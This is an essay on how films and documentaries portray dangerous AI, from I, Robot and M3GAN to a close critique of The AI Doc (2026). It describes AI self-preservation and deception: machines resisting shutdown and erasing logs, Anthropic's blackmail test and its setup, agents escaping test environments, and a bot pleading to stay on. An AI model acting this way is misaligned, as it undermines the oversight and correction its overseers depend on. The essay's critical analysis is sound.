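The robots of *I, Robot* obey the Three Laws that Isaac Asimov published in 1942. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with the other two. VIKI, the computer that controls the newest robots, concludes that people will cause their own extinction unless someone restrains them, and that the first law therefore forbids standing by. VIKI imposes a curfew, and its robots attack those who resist.

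Obedience ranks below preventing harm to humans in Asimov's Three Laws. A robot must therefore refuse an order to shut down if it expects people to come to harm while it is idle, so the apparent safeguards prevent people from turning it off. To justify violence, VIKI must also consider humanity as a whole instead of each person. The machines in Asimov's 1950 story "The Evitable Conflict" reason the same way, but they manage the world economy quietly, without open violence.

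*I, Robot* has a smaller and better example in the past of its hero, the detective Del Spooner. A robot pulled him out of a sinking car and left a 12-year-old girl to drown, because his chance of survival was 45% and hers was 11%. The robot made no error by its own measure, but Spooner thinks that any human being would have tried to save the child.

In *Age of Ultron*, the inventor Tony Stark wants a system to defend the whole planet and secretly completes it using an alien intelligence he doesn't understand. Ultron wakes up, briefly examines humanity and decides to exterminate it for the sake of peace. The plot is crude, but the logic is sound. If the machine in the invented problem could kill everyone without starting a war, the chance of a later war would be zero, and no option could do better under its first instruction. Ultron is a poor example of the type, though, because it is vain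 and sarcastic and has a grudge against Stark, so the film is mostly a rebellion story.

*M3GAN* has a similar weakness. Gemma, a toy designer, builds a robot doll and tells it to protect her orphaned niece Cady from physical and emotional harm. "Emotional harm" has no obvious limit. M3GAN kills a dog that has attacked the girl, then goes after a bully and a bad-tempered neighbour. When Gemma gets suspicious, she finds the doll's video logs damaged or missing, and when her colleagues try to shut it down, it switches itself back on. All of this follows from the order. In the last act, however, the film gives up this consistency to make M3GAN a monster. The doll fights to be Cady's only guardian and finally attacks Cady, which no reading of the order allows.

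### What the research adds

At their best, these films are closer to the research than rebellion stories are, because the harm follows from what people asked for. They also give a sensible account of how people lose control. To make their systems more reliable, the makers of Colossus and the engineers in *WarGames* remove the people who could have intervened.

A machine clever enough to run the world would probably know what its makers had meant, and a common objection is that this makes the whole idea silly. But knowing what they meant wouldn't necessarily make the machine do it. Colossus understands Forbin perfectly well but acts on its instruction rather than his wishes. In his interview with Nautilus, Soares compares this to evolution. Natural selection rewarded the human genome only for reproductive fitness, yet it produced people who use birth control, many of whom know what selection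 favoured and don't care. The comparison is loose, since evolution never intended anything, but it shows that a capable mind can understand the process that shaped it without sharing its "goal".

The objection is stronger against the broom, or any machine that takes words too literally. A system that can follow a conversation is unlikely to flood a workshop because it misunderstood the word "full". The harder cases are those where it understands the request but pursues something else.

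The films mislead most about where a machine's goal comes from. Nearly all these machines have a short, explicit order, so the lesson seems to be that people should word their orders more carefully. Soares thinks the more important difficulty is that people don't yet know how to make a very capable system pursue a goal, even if they know exactly which goal to give it. Developers reward behaviour they like and penalise behaviour they don't, and the system may end up with a goal that only loosely matches the one they intended. The agent that ignored the coin and ran to its old place learned its mistake through this kind of training. No villain in these films is quite like that agent, although Ultron comes close, since nobody finds out how a defence programme turned into a plan for extermination.

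A machine given explicit written orders can also explain itself, and screenwriters make full use of this. VIKI and Colossus both explain their reasoning accurately and in clear English. Wiener, however, thought that the designers of learning machines would not really understand how the machines reached their conclusions or what many of their moves were meant to achieve. A real designer in Forbin's position might have to guess Colossus's goal from its actions, and might guess wrong.

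Most of the endings are too easy. In *Alphaville* (1965), a secret agent beats the computer that runs a city by giving it a riddle it can't solve. WOPR learns just in time that nuclear war can't be won, and when Spooner destroys VIKI, every robot goes back to normal at once. These endings assume one central machine that people can reach and that gives them time to think. The 700 agents in the OpenAI incident of 2026 took a task too far, like the machines in these films, but there was no central computer to destroy.

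## Why screen fiction prefers hostile machines with bodies

Screenwriters have practical reasons for giving a dangerous AI one central computer that the hero can reach. A feature film has about two hours and must earn back its cost, so it is a poor fit for most of the dangers that researchers describe.

### What a script needs from its machine

Screen fiction usually needs someone to play the machine. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, based *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) on four workshops it held with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. The more than 150 experts who took part noted that people tend to picture other minds, including gods and angels, in human form, and that imaginary machines often do human jobs. Film and television also need bodies to show, and viewers identify easily with the robots of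 *Westworld* because human actors play them. The report's main examples of AI without a body come from a short story by E. M. Forster and novels by Robert Heinlein and Iain M. Banks. Novelists picture minds in human form as readily as screenwriters do, so the need for something to film probably explains much of the difference between written and screen fiction, although a good voice can be enough, as it is for HAL.

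A body puts the machine in one place, where a character can destroy it. Sarah Connor crushes the first Terminator in a hydraulic press. A program that has copied itself to other people's servers cannot be destroyed that way. Much of the AI in use also has no body. The Royal Society (2017) mentions systems that help doctors detect breast cancer or speed up the emergency response to floods.

A villain needs a motive that an audience can grasp within a scene or two, and misalignment doesn't supply one. The agent that ran to where its coin used to be wasn't hostile to anyone, and a script about it would need a lot of explaining before it frightened an audience. So writers add a grudge or a craving, as in M3GAN, where an order to protect a child turns into jealousy. They keep the loss of control but change its cause. Gabriel Recchia, who analysed a dataset of more than 100,000 film subtitles for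 the workshops, found that control, or the loss of it, comes up repeatedly in films about AI.

Screen fiction also needs a danger that viewers can see, and much of what worries researchers looks like normal operation. If a hostile machine gives good advice while it waits for a better chance of success, there is nothing to film until it acts. Slow harm is even harder to film. A single scene can't show doctors gradually losing a skill, and the Royal Society acknowledges that biased decisions and lost privacy are often hard to turn into compelling stories.

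If the hero is going to win, the enemy needs a weakness, so the story can't use a system so far ahead of people that they never get to fight it. It also can't use most of the remedies researchers work on, such as testing a system before its release or keeping it away from missiles, because these would prevent the conflict. The machine wins in *Colossus*, which never got a film sequel.

Sequels matter because studios like to repeat what has already made money. The Royal Society quotes the director Lana Wachowski's complaint that "movies are green-lit based on past movies" and cites the Terminator series, which reached its sixth film in 2019. Returning machines often change sides. The Terminator, HAL and M3GAN all help people in a second film, and the characters learn to trust them after an hour or so of good behaviour, although a machine hiding hostile aims could behave the same way. Copying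 can also spread new kinds of story, because one unusual hit gives investors a different model and streaming services have made it easier for small productions to find a large audience.

### What the counts show

Content analyses, which count defined features across a set of films, confirm that screen fiction prefers machines with bodies, but not that it prefers hostile ones. In *Does cinema form the future of robotics?* (2021), Saffari, Hosseini and colleagues catalogued the robots of popular science-fiction films. Oliveira and Yadollahi studied relationships between robots and people in a smaller set of films. In *Who makes AI?* (2023), Cave, Dihal and colleagues studied the characters who build the machines.

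| Study | Sample | Main counts |
|---|---|---|
| Saffari and colleagues | 134 films with 108 different robots | 74 robots are humanoid, and 68 of those deal with people at nearly human level; 49 of 59 servants and assistants stay loyal |
| Oliveira and Yadollahi | 34 popular films and franchises | Robots are either very sociable or violent, and sociable slightly more often |
| Cave and colleagues | 142 influential films with AI (1920–2020), out of a list of 1,413 | 86 films feature makers of AI; 9 of the 116 makers are female |

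Servant robots on screen are much more likely to be faithful than murderous. Hostile machines are the norm only in films where the AI is the threat, but those are the machines people remember. A count of robots doesn't reflect this, because it gives a comic sidekick the same weight as a villain.

The largest count also relies on an untidy sample. Saffari and colleagues chose films mainly for their current popularity and required only an IMDb score above 5 out of 10. About a third of the films came from the last five years and fewer than 6% from before 1980. *Colossus* and *WarGames* are missing. The list of robots includes Iron Man, Inspector Gadget and Doctor Octopus, who are all people with machinery attached. A franchise that reuses the same robots counts once, however many films it has. Nearly all the films are in English, and the team calls the lack of Japanese animation "a huge drawback".

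Cave and colleagues selected films by revenue or prizes, which leaves out small productions and television. They report that men make up 92% of AI makers on screen, compared with 78% of the real AI workforce. The nine female makers they count include an alien and a company run by an emoji, and the earliest appears in a 1997 *Austin Powers* film.

Their other figures are more relevant to AI risk. They classed 38 of the 116 makers as geniuses, all but one of them male. In 19 films a man builds a human-like machine to satisfy a personal wish, such as replacing someone he has lost. A company makes the AI in 32 films, and the military does in 10. The brilliant man with a private obsession is common enough to take attention away from much of what researchers worry about, such as large teams in which nobody understands the whole system and firms that rush because a competitor is close behind.

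Neither team counted the reasons machines become dangerous or the ways people lose control of them. Claims about how often the cause in films is a badly specified goal, rather than resentment or a bad owner, therefore still rest on examples.

Hirotaka Osawa and colleagues sorted 115 AIs from science-fiction films into human-like characters, intelligent machines, helpers such as vehicles, and infrastructure. In *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása*, a Hungarian review of research on science fiction and AI, Pintér (2026) thinks this variety makes the usual complaint about stereotyped robots much too simple. Pintér suggests that either the experts who complain don't notice the variety or the media keep picking the same few examples. The second explanation has some support, since the Royal Society says many British news outlets use a picture of the Terminator whenever they write about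 AI safety.

### The stories that experts miss

The Royal Society's broader complaint is that stories about AI are too extreme. Exaggerated hopes lead to hype and then disappointment, while exaggerated fears can produce bad regulation or distract people from present harms. Participants in the workshops suggested drawing new stories from everyday uses of AI and from intelligences without a single body, including ant colonies and businesses. A business seems a particularly good model because it can pursue a goal through hundreds of employees who don't much care about that goal.

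For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 scholars in the summer of 2020 and heard similar complaints. The scholars mentioned *The Terminator* more often than any other film, followed by *2001*. They thought AI stories present AI either as a cure for everything or as a threat to replace people and drive them extinct. They wanted more stories about small, real benefits in settings writers rarely use, such as farms, factories and postal sorting, and about what ordinary people would like AI to do for them.

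These are the scholars' opinions. Of the 142 films that Cave and colleagues examined, 86 show or refer to at least one maker, although several of the scholars said that films often hide the people who design and operate the machines.

Other opinions look weaker now. In interviews held more than two years before ChatGPT came out, almost all the scholars thought superintelligence belonged in fiction, and one said the same of human-level AI. The Royal Society wrote in 2018 that human-like AI might take decades or centuries, if it was possible at all. These views affect their lists of missing stories, because people who regard loss of control as a fantasy are unlikely to ask for better films about it. Someone who takes it seriously might ask for a film about the slow drift in Christiano's first scenario.

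### Science advisers and working prototypes

Scientists sometimes work on a film to improve its script, and many of them want the audience to like what it sees. In *The Future Is Now*, David Kirby (2010) describes how they use films to promote inventions that don't exist yet, which he calls "diegetic prototypes" after "diegesis", the film scholars' word for the fictional world. In that world the invention works, people need it and it does no harm.

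In *Threshold* (1981), a surgeon gives a young woman a permanent artificial heart. Robert Jarvik, who had invented a real artificial heart, designed the film's version and was among 11 doctors who advised the production. The film's scenes build a case for the device. Another patient's body rejects a donor heart, which shows the need for an artificial one. The doctors promise the woman that she will still be the same person. When the surgeon switches the heart on, it gives a faint, reassuring whir. Surgeons in Utah implanted the device Jarvik had invented in a patient in December 1982, about a year after the film came out.

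For *Minority Report* (2002), John Underkoffler designed a computer that Tom Cruise's character controls by moving his hands in the air. He worked out strict rules for the gestures and persuaded the director, Steven Spielberg, to include a mishap in which Cruise's character reaches out to shake somebody's hand and everything on the screen flies into a corner. The mishap looked like a flaw, but it countered sceptics' doubts that such a system would be sensitive enough to follow a hand. Underkoffler then found the money for a real prototype, as Kirby explained in an interview with the curator Emmet Byrne (Byrne, in *Too Much Truth*).

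Kirby picked cases that illustrate his idea well, so we can't tell from them how often such efforts fail. He argues that popular plots need technology that works, because an unreliable device would hold up the story. A film about dangerous AI therefore tends to show an AI that is superb at its job and doesn't invent facts or write faulty code as real systems do. As a result, the film shows off the technology while warning about it.

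A film's depiction of a technology may have more effect than its warning about it. In *The Lawnmower Man* (1992), a man called Jobe uses virtual reality to try to take over all the world's computers. These scenes angered people who were promoting virtual reality, yet Kirby counts the film among those that led directly to funding for the real technology.

Advisers who fear a technology can use the same techniques. Kirby told Byrne that some scientists treat a film like the Ghost of Christmas Future in Dickens, who reveals a bleak outcome that people can still prevent. But film-makers have the final say over what appears on screen. Kirby calls it "just manipulation" when scientists use a story only to push the public towards one position, and that applies to warnings about AI as much as to advertisements for it.

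### The case for exaggeration

Much of this criticism assumes that films about AI should be accurate. Isabella Hermann, whose work Pintér summarises, argues that people mistake fictional AI for a forecast when it is a dramatic device and a metaphor for human worries. *Westworld* is partly about how people treat those they own, so the story would not work with machines that had no feelings, even though they would be more realistic.

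Luke Goode argues in the same review that stories about AI often distort the technology but give lay people a way into a very abstract subject. Jenny Kitzinger, who interviewed scientists and policy makers, calls science fiction an alibi because scientists can blame it for the public's fears and then dismiss those fears without answering them. Fear can also be useful. Some participants in the Royal Society's workshops thought that frightening stories about nuclear power had helped make people in the field take safety seriously.

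Hermann's argument is a better defence of the films than of people who cite them as evidence about AI. She complains that humanoid robots and self-aware machines draw attention away from government surveillance, biased models and the exploitation of workers. Exaggeration helps people think when it enlarges something real, as *Colossus* does with a badly chosen goal, but it helps much less when it replaces the real cause with a different one. A viewer who thinks hard about a robot's resentment may learn something about injustice but will learn nothing about how training goes wrong.

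### Japan, China and India

Hostile machines seem to be less common in Japanese fiction, so drama itself probably doesn't require them. The Royal Society contrasts the Terminator, the usual image of AI in Britain, with Doraemon, a podgy and friendly blue robot cat. Astro Boy, the hero of a manga that ran from 1952 to 1968, is friendly too. Tetsujin-28, from a manga of 1956, is a remote-controlled robot with no will of its own, so any danger comes from whoever holds the controls. But Japanese fiction also gives most of its AI a body, so the body probably comes from the demands of storytelling, while the hostility owes more to local tradition. This comparison rests on a few famous characters, though, and the workshops concentrated on the English-speaking West.

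The evidence on China is less direct. Nathaniel Ming Curran and colleagues compared American and Chinese press reports on the 2016 match between the program AlphaGo and the Go master Lee Sedol. According to Pintér, the Chinese papers were less inclined to treat the program as a threat, and the researchers attributed this partly to the absence of apocalyptic AI stories in Chinese science fiction. That explanation is a guess about fiction based on newspapers, and it looks weaker since *The Wandering Earth* (2019), a huge Chinese hit in which a space station's computer, MOSS, gives up on saving the Earth and an astronaut has to set it on fire with vodka. In the Indian film *Enthiran* (2010), a robot falls in love with its maker's fiancée and, after a rival scientist tampers with it, builds an army of copies of itself. Dangerous machines appeal to audiences beyond the West, and Japan's friendly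 robots may be the exception.

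## Documentaries built on interviews with experts and company heads

Documentary makers have the same trouble with AI as screenwriters, because much of what worries researchers can't be filmed. They can't invent a robot to show instead, so most of them interview people who know the technology and edit the answers into an argument. The people who know most about the strongest systems work for the companies that build them, and a company can decline an interview without giving a reason. A director who gets those interviews still has to choose the other speakers, decide whose claims come first and find images for things that can't be seen. Some directors also end their films by telling viewers what to do.

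### Musk, Sutskever and the anthill

*Do You Trust This Computer?* (2018), by the American director Chris Paine, is an early example. Paine interviewed computer scientists, entrepreneurs and a co-creator of the *Westworld* series, but the film is best known for its interview with Elon Musk. Musk warns of an AI dictator that, unlike a human one, would never die. He also says a machine could destroy humanity without hating it, just as people building a road destroy an anthill in the way without hating ants. Musk had a stake in the industry, since he ran Tesla, which develops self-driving software, and had co-founded OpenAI. He also funded part of the film's distribution by paying for it to stream free for a weekend.

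*iHuman* (2019), by the Norwegian director Tonje Hessen Schei, gives more room to harms that AI already causes, especially surveillance. In the film, Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, says very bluntly that he expects advanced AI to treat people roughly as people treat animals. We're fond of them, but we don't ask their permission before we build a highway. The safety researcher Jeffrey Ladish also uses the example of a highway, with an anthill, in *The AI Doc* (2026), according to *Movie Review* by the blogger TheZvi.

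The ant comparison is a good image because it shows in one sentence that AI could be dangerous without hating people. But it assumes the two things in dispute, that AI will be as far above people as people are above ants and that it won't care about them. All three films use the comparison, which doesn't explain why either assumption is true.

Greg Kohs followed Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and his staff for five years to make *The Thinking Game* (2024). This let him film researchers failing and trying again at AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, instead of only interviewing them about it. The film is mainly a portrait of a likeable scientist with a noble aim. It makes a strong case for the benefits of AI but raises few doubts about the company, which later put the film on its own YouTube channel.

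### Eighty emails and six replies

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* is the most ambitious film of this kind so far. Its directors are Daniel Roher, whose *Navalny* won an Oscar in 2023, and Charlie Tyrell. Part of the impulse for the film came from Tristan Harris, who also appears in it. Harris co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns about the effects of social media and AI, and was the main figure in *The Social Dilemma* (2020). He told the podcaster Shapira, in *Tristan Harris and Ted Tremper are WAKING UP Humanity to AI Extinction!*, that people inside the AI labs asked him to raise the alarm after ChatGPT came out. He then told friends who had made *Everything Everywhere All at Once* that he would love to see a film about AI. Two of them, Daniel Kwan and Jonathan Wang, became producers.

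Another producer, Ted Tremper, had the job of getting people to talk. According to an Associated Press report on WTOP, he sent more than 80 emails to industry leaders and got six replies. Off-the-record conversations with those six led him to other people and finally to the company heads. The team interviewed about 140 people in advance, according to Silverstein's *“The AI Doc” Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer* (2026). More than 40 then spoke on camera, and the transcripts ran to about 3,300 pages. The filmmakers had hoped to finish in a year but needed almost three.

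Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Hassabis agreed to interviews with Roher. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta never responded, according to eDiscovery Today's *The AI Doc* (2026), and Musk, who had made time in 2018, accepted but then became too busy. Empty chairs represent both men in the film.

The drawback of Tremper's method is that a producer who works through introductions meets people who know one another, and critics noticed how familiar the names were. Muldowney and Bender (2026), in *A tale of two "AI" documentaries*, suspect that most of them came from *TIME* magazine's 2023 list of a hundred people in AI. The film also has a lot of speakers for its 104 minutes. Even if it had no animation or family scenes, 40 speakers would get about two and a half minutes each.

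One producer complained that the film was out of date the minute they started making it. In Focus Features' promotional interview *The Human Beings Who Made The AI Doc*, Kwan says they therefore focused on why companies release AI so fast and much less on what the systems could do at the time. That was a sensible choice, and it's probably why the film was still usable in the autumn.

Tyrell avoided imagery that looked digital and used stop-motion animation and drawings from Roher's notebook. The film doesn't center on a killer robot, but it is still partly shaped by the need to show a visible danger. TheZvi, who admires the film, would have put less emphasis on weapons and physical destruction.

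### "Is now a terrible time to have a kid?"

Roher's wife, the film-maker Caroline Lindy, is pregnant when the film begins, and he asks his interviewees whether people should still have children. Eliezer Yudkowsky says he won't have any under these circumstances. Amodei advises doing whatever you would have done anyway. The optimists tell Roher there has never been a better time, and Altman says he isn't scared and is expecting a baby.

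The question of whether to have a child works well on screen because people who usually talk about probabilities have to give a definite answer. But it doesn't measure the danger, since someone who gives extinction a 20% chance may still want a child. TheZvi, who fears extinction, sides with the optimists on this because he thinks even a life cut short is far better for the child than never existing.

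The frame also casts Roher as an ordinary man who knows nothing and wants to understand. The film assumes no knowledge, and Tremper likes to mention that his 78-year-old father, who has never owned a laptop, could follow it. Wang calls Roher the film's "BS meter" because he stops people and asks what exactly they mean. But people can explain a claim without proving it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *Movie Review* that his wife thought the film's biggest flaw was that Roher never drops the role, even in front of the most important people in AI.

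### Whose claims come first

The film presents four groups, one after another.

| Group | Among the speakers | What they tell Roher | What they base it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimists | Yudkowsky, Ladish, Connor Leahy, Ajeya Cotra | AI that is smarter than people may wipe them out | Comparisons with animals, and a blackmail test |
| Optimists | Peter Diamandis, Guillaume Verdon, Daniela Amodei | AI will bring cures, clean energy and plenty | The benefits of earlier technology |
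| Critics of present harms | Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru | AI already does damage | Deepfakes, inequality and the use of water and power |
| Company heads | Altman, Dario Amodei, Hassabis | No company can get out of the race alone | Their own experience |

The film is ordered as a story in which Roher gets frightened, Lindy sends him to find some hope, the hope turns out to have a dark side, and he goes to the people in charge. Muldowney and Bender noticed that many clips in the later part come from interviews viewers have already seen, although Roher presents himself as talking to new people. His change of mind may well have been real, as TheZvi believes, but the editors built the sequence on screen, and it is not a record of how the change happened.

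The company heads speak last of the film's four groups, which gives them something close to the final word on their own conduct. If they spoke first, everyone else could answer them. Opening with the critics would give viewers some idea of how often the industry exaggerates before they heard the frightening predictions.

### Extinction, jobs and power

When Roher suggests to Yudkowsky that he fears the collapse of humanity, Yudkowsky corrects him, saying he fears "the abrupt extermination". Harris adds that he knows people working on AI risk who don't expect their children to reach high school. Nearly every review quotes the line. There is no reason to doubt that such people exist, but Harris is reporting the beliefs of unnamed people who are far more pessimistic than the median researcher in the AI Impacts survey.

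The pessimists do give an argument. Ladish explains instrumental goals with the example of a machine that can't fetch the coffee if it's dead, and Leahy thinks it is plainly unsafe to make things more capable than ourselves. But TheZvi doesn't remember hearing the word "alignment", and at least one viewer misunderstood them, commenting on Aaronson's review that the pessimists seemed worried about lost jobs and human misuse, not about AI acting on its own. Aaronson replied that several of them had clearly said otherwise.

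One speaker, discussing jobs, says that machines don't need sleep or breaks and won't join a union. Splice Today's *Will AI Destroy or Save the World?* (2026), by a reviewer who knows one of the producers, describes how the film imagines that Roher's son might grow up to be a poet on a Greek island because nobody has to work any more. The animated island then dissolves into a camp of homeless people. The machines can do the same work in both futures, but the money goes to different people.

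The film's passage on power also pairs a benefit with dangers. An AI that can tutor each child can also deliver propaganda tailored to each citizen, and a few companies may end up with most of the wealth. Book and Film Globe's review, *‘The A.I. Doc’ Explores the Perils and the Promise of AI*, highlights the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears cheap, total surveillance and a loss of trust that would make democracy impossible. This argument about power is the most persuasive part of the film's case because it doesn't depend on superhuman AI and holds even if every system does what its owner wants.

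The company heads agree with some of this. TechRepublic's *New Sundance Film Examines AI Anxiety, Power, and the Future of Humanity* reports that Altman tells Roher it is "impossible" to promise him everything will be fine. Asked for a safety plan, Altman says that a company builds a new model, tests it carefully, releases it gradually and takes the next step if it proves safe. He also argues that OpenAI's lead over its competitors gives it time for testing. That is true only as long as OpenAI leads. When Roher asks what happens if it falls behind, Altman replies that it depends on who gets ahead.

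*The AI Doc* (2026), a viewers' guide by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, objects that tests reveal how a system behaves in the situations people thought to test, but can't show what a much more capable system would do with options it has never had before. The machine in the *Colossus* calculation would pass every such test until it was ready to seize power. Altman's plan is reasonable for dangers that start small, but it does little against one that appears only once the system is strong enough to seize power.

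### Three claims and their sources

Techdirt's *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*, a hostile review by the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, disputes three statements in the film.

Roher asks whether it is true that nobody taught an Anthropic model to use blackmail, as it did in a test. Ladish answers that it "learned to do that on its own". Weiss-Blatt objects that the researchers went through hundreds of prompts to get this result. Anthropic's May 2025 report on the model, Claude Opus 4, partly supports both accounts. The model played an assistant at an invented company, where emails revealed that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. Its instructions told it to consider the long-term consequences for its goals. Even when the emails said that the new model would share its values, it tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of the runs. But Anthropic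 had designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail him or accept its replacement. Anthropic found that the model preferred milder methods, such as pleading by email, when they were available.

Nobody taught the model to blackmail people, but the experiment's designers closed off its other options, which Ladish doesn't mention in his answer. Some viewers miss this too. Splice Today correctly describes the episode as a simulated exercise, but Silverstein, writing for the Sundance festival after the premiere, described a system that blackmailed a chief executive because it feared being replaced, and didn't mention an experiment.

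Leahy's claim that selling a sandwich is subject to more regulation than developing AI is right about needing permission in advance, but wrong about the law as a whole. Techdirt points out that existing laws, including those on fraud, discrimination and privacy, also apply to AI, and quotes Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, making the same point. Those laws mostly govern what people do with a system, whereas Leahy was talking about building one. A New York sandwich shop needs a permit before it opens, but when the film came out, no American company needed one to train a powerful model. By then, though, a California law required the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and the European Union had its own rules.

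The journalist Karen Hao says in the film that data centres may put people at risk of running out of drinking water. Weiss-Blatt answers with figures from Maricopa County in Arizona, where data centres used about 905 million gallons in a year and golf courses 29 billion. Data centres therefore used about 3% as much water as golf courses, and roughly 0.1% of the county's total. She also mentions that Hao had to correct a water figure in her book that was wrong by a factor of 4,500. That correction is embarrassing but concerns a different statement. The county figures are more relevant, and they make a general shortage caused by AI look unlikely. They don't rule out a shortage in a single dry town with a large data centre and a small reservoir, but viewers needed to hear which town Hao had in mind.

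Each of these claims is based on a fact but makes it sound more alarming than it is, and one more question from Roher would have been enough to correct the exaggeration.

### A platform for hype?

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, agreed to an interview because she thought Roher wanted to make sense of the talk about AI. She left the Sundance screening angry. In an article, she and Decca Muldowney describe the film as a vehicle for hype, both from people who predict doom and from people selling AI. The two camps disagree about whether superhuman AI will be good for us, but both tell viewers that it's coming and will have enormous effects, which suits the companies selling it.

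In one of her examples, a speaker claims that AI makes images "from scratch", although image generators depend on huge collections of pictures by other people. In another, a speaker expects AI to find the patterns of the entire universe because language models have found the patterns in sentences. Roher challenges neither claim. Muldowney and Bender also cite a report in *Variety* that the public relations teams of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind were impressed by the film, and treat this as proof that it can't be trusted. It's a reason for suspicion, but MIRI (2026), which wants to ban what these companies do, called the film excellent in its newsletter and urged supporters to buy tickets.

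Bender's argument is weaker when she dismisses the systems that both camps expect as "imaginary". By September 2026, Antena 3's *Un documentar nou pe Netflix arată „care-i faza” cu AI-ul* (2026) could list real cases of AI models that had broken out of their test environments, and it argued that some of the film's warnings had already come true. A director who had treated the whole subject as hype would have looked mistaken within months.

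The makers had a different aim from the one she expected. Roher told the Associated Press that he sees catastrophe and promise "at the same time" and is comforted that people can steer between them. Kwan wanted to show where the camps overlap. The film did well by that standard. About 86% of the 57 reviews that Rotten Tomatoes collected are positive. Aaronson, who knows about half of the interviewees, considers it an excellent introduction for newcomers and could hardly improve on its message. Both Verdon, who wants to speed up AI development, and several people who want to stop it found the film balanced.

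Reviewers who wanted an investigation were disappointed. TheWrap's *‘The AI Doc’ Review* argues that the people describing AI's benefits have given no reason to trust them, and that the dangers need far more explanation. Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future* also asks for more scrutiny and prefers *Ghost in the Machine*, a rival documentary about the industry's roots in eugenics. Weiss-Blatt complains that the film presents extreme pessimists and eminent scientists as equals, and that nobody mentions the pessimists' more drastic proposals, such as Leahy's 20-year pause.

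All of these critics are right that the film balances its guest list more than its arguments. The pessimists explain why they're afraid. The optimists, as TheZvi observes, say little more than that technology has been good so far, and the film covers the concerns of the critics of present harms only briefly. But it doesn't follow that there is no good case for being unworried, as TheZvi concludes. The economist Robin Hanson noted that better arguments exist, and optimists elsewhere do make some, such as AI's dependence on human labour. The film runs 104 minutes and draws on 3,300 pages of transcripts, so viewers can't tell whether a missing argument was never made or was cut.

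### What viewers are supposed to do

The film closes with a code that viewers can scan to reach a campaign website, though Kwan says the film "doesn't tell you what to do". Before that, Lindy dismisses Roher's resolution to be a good husband and father as "kumbaya bullshit", and the discussion turns to politics. eDiscovery Today lists the demands as openness about what the labs are building, independent testing, legal liability for harm, agreements between the great powers, and public pressure to achieve all this.

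These demands address some of the film's dangers much better than others. A company that has to pay for the damage will think harder about biased decisions or an unsafe chatbot. But liability won't deter a company from risking a disaster that kills everyone, and an independent examiner faces the same limits as the company's own testers. If Yudkowsky is right, the demands are far too weak, which is why MIRI tells viewers of the film that only an international ban on smarter-than-human AI would be enough. If he's wrong, the first half hour has frightened people more than necessary to win their support for moderate and fairly sensible rules. Roher never has to choose between these views, because nobody in the film asks which demand addresses which danger.

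The ending also brings back Harris. Weiss-Blatt points out that the film places him between the pessimists and the optimists, and that his view gradually becomes the film's own. But Harris told Shapira that he puts the chance of a bad future above 50% without a change of course, which is closer to the pessimists' view. His organisation has also received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extinction risk, for policy work and a more unified message among people worried about that risk. Harris has no financial stake in the film, and his opinions are public. But he isn't a neutral witness, because he helped start the project, appears in it as a guide and runs a group that recruits its viewers. The film should have told its audience about these connections.

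The Center for Humane Technology recruits openly on its page for the film *The AI Doc*, where it offers a discussion guide, a report with seven principles for laws and product design, and membership in the Human Movement.

### Netflix and the "kill switch"

The film opened in American cinemas on 27 March 2026 and earned about $1.3 million there. It began streaming on Peacock on 15 May and on Netflix on 15 September. That day, Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) asked supporters to create "massive public pressure" by sharing the film with five people and hosting a screening.

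Some people found the date suspicious, with little reason. Becker (2026) wrote in *What Are the Odds?*, on the conservative site RedState, that Netflix had released an "AI doomer doc" just as a bill for an AI "kill switch" came before the Senate. The News International's *Netflix’s ‘The AI Doc’ sparks questions over its release timing* (2026) took up the same theme. But the film premiered in January, long before the bill, and came to Netflix exactly four months after it came to Peacock, which looks more like the end of a licensing term than a plot. The senator behind the bill was also a Republican, which makes a conspiracy with liberal Hollywood less likely.

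After a series of break-ins by AI agents alarmed many people, the campaigners made use of the moment. In October, Roher and Harris appeared on the left-leaning news programme *Democracy Now!*. Roher had said earlier in the year that he thought things would be OK, but in Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026) he admits, "I'm really scared".

In the film's best-known line about the race, Amodei tells Roher that the train isn't going to stop and that anybody who steps in front of it will "get squished". By September, however, company heads including Amodei were asking for a slower pace, as Antena 3 reported. He hadn't necessarily changed his mind, because a single company that stops can be overtaken, whereas an agreement would slow all of them at once. Harris made the same point on *Democracy Now!*, arguing that the race changes once everyone fears losing together more than losing to a rival.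 The film would have been better if somebody had explained this distinction to Roher, because a race that nobody can stop alone calls for a very different response from viewers than one that nobody can stop at all.

### When the company head doesn't answer

Besides *The AI Doc*, documentaries shown in 2026 included *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About*, which played at the Tribeca festival, and *Deepfaking Sam Altman*, which screened in a few American cinemas. The director of the latter, Adam Bhala Lough, never got his interview with Altman. *Sam Altman turned down a documentary’s requests to talk* (Liedtke, 2026) reports that Lough emailed and phoned for months and heard nothing.

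Lough hired an engineer in India to build a "Sam Bot", an AI copy of Sam Altman with his slow, soothing way of talking, and interviewed it instead. Lawyers warned him of the legal risk, but he felt safe because OpenAI had released a chatbot that sounded like the actress Scarlett Johansson after she had refused to lend it her voice.

The film is much weaker as evidence about AI. When Lough plans to switch the bot off permanently, it pleads with him to keep it running, not for its own sake but "for the sake of the greater good". Liedtke sees this as a demonstration of AI's tendency toward manipulation and self-preservation. It could be, but the bot was built to play a persuasive executive on camera in a film about dangerous AI, and that role is enough to prompt such a speech. HAL made a similar one in 1968. The blackmail test was reported with a description of the set-up and a count of the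 runs, while Lough offers one conversation, and *Deepfaking Sam Altman AI Film Review* suggests that parts of the film may have been scripted and acted.

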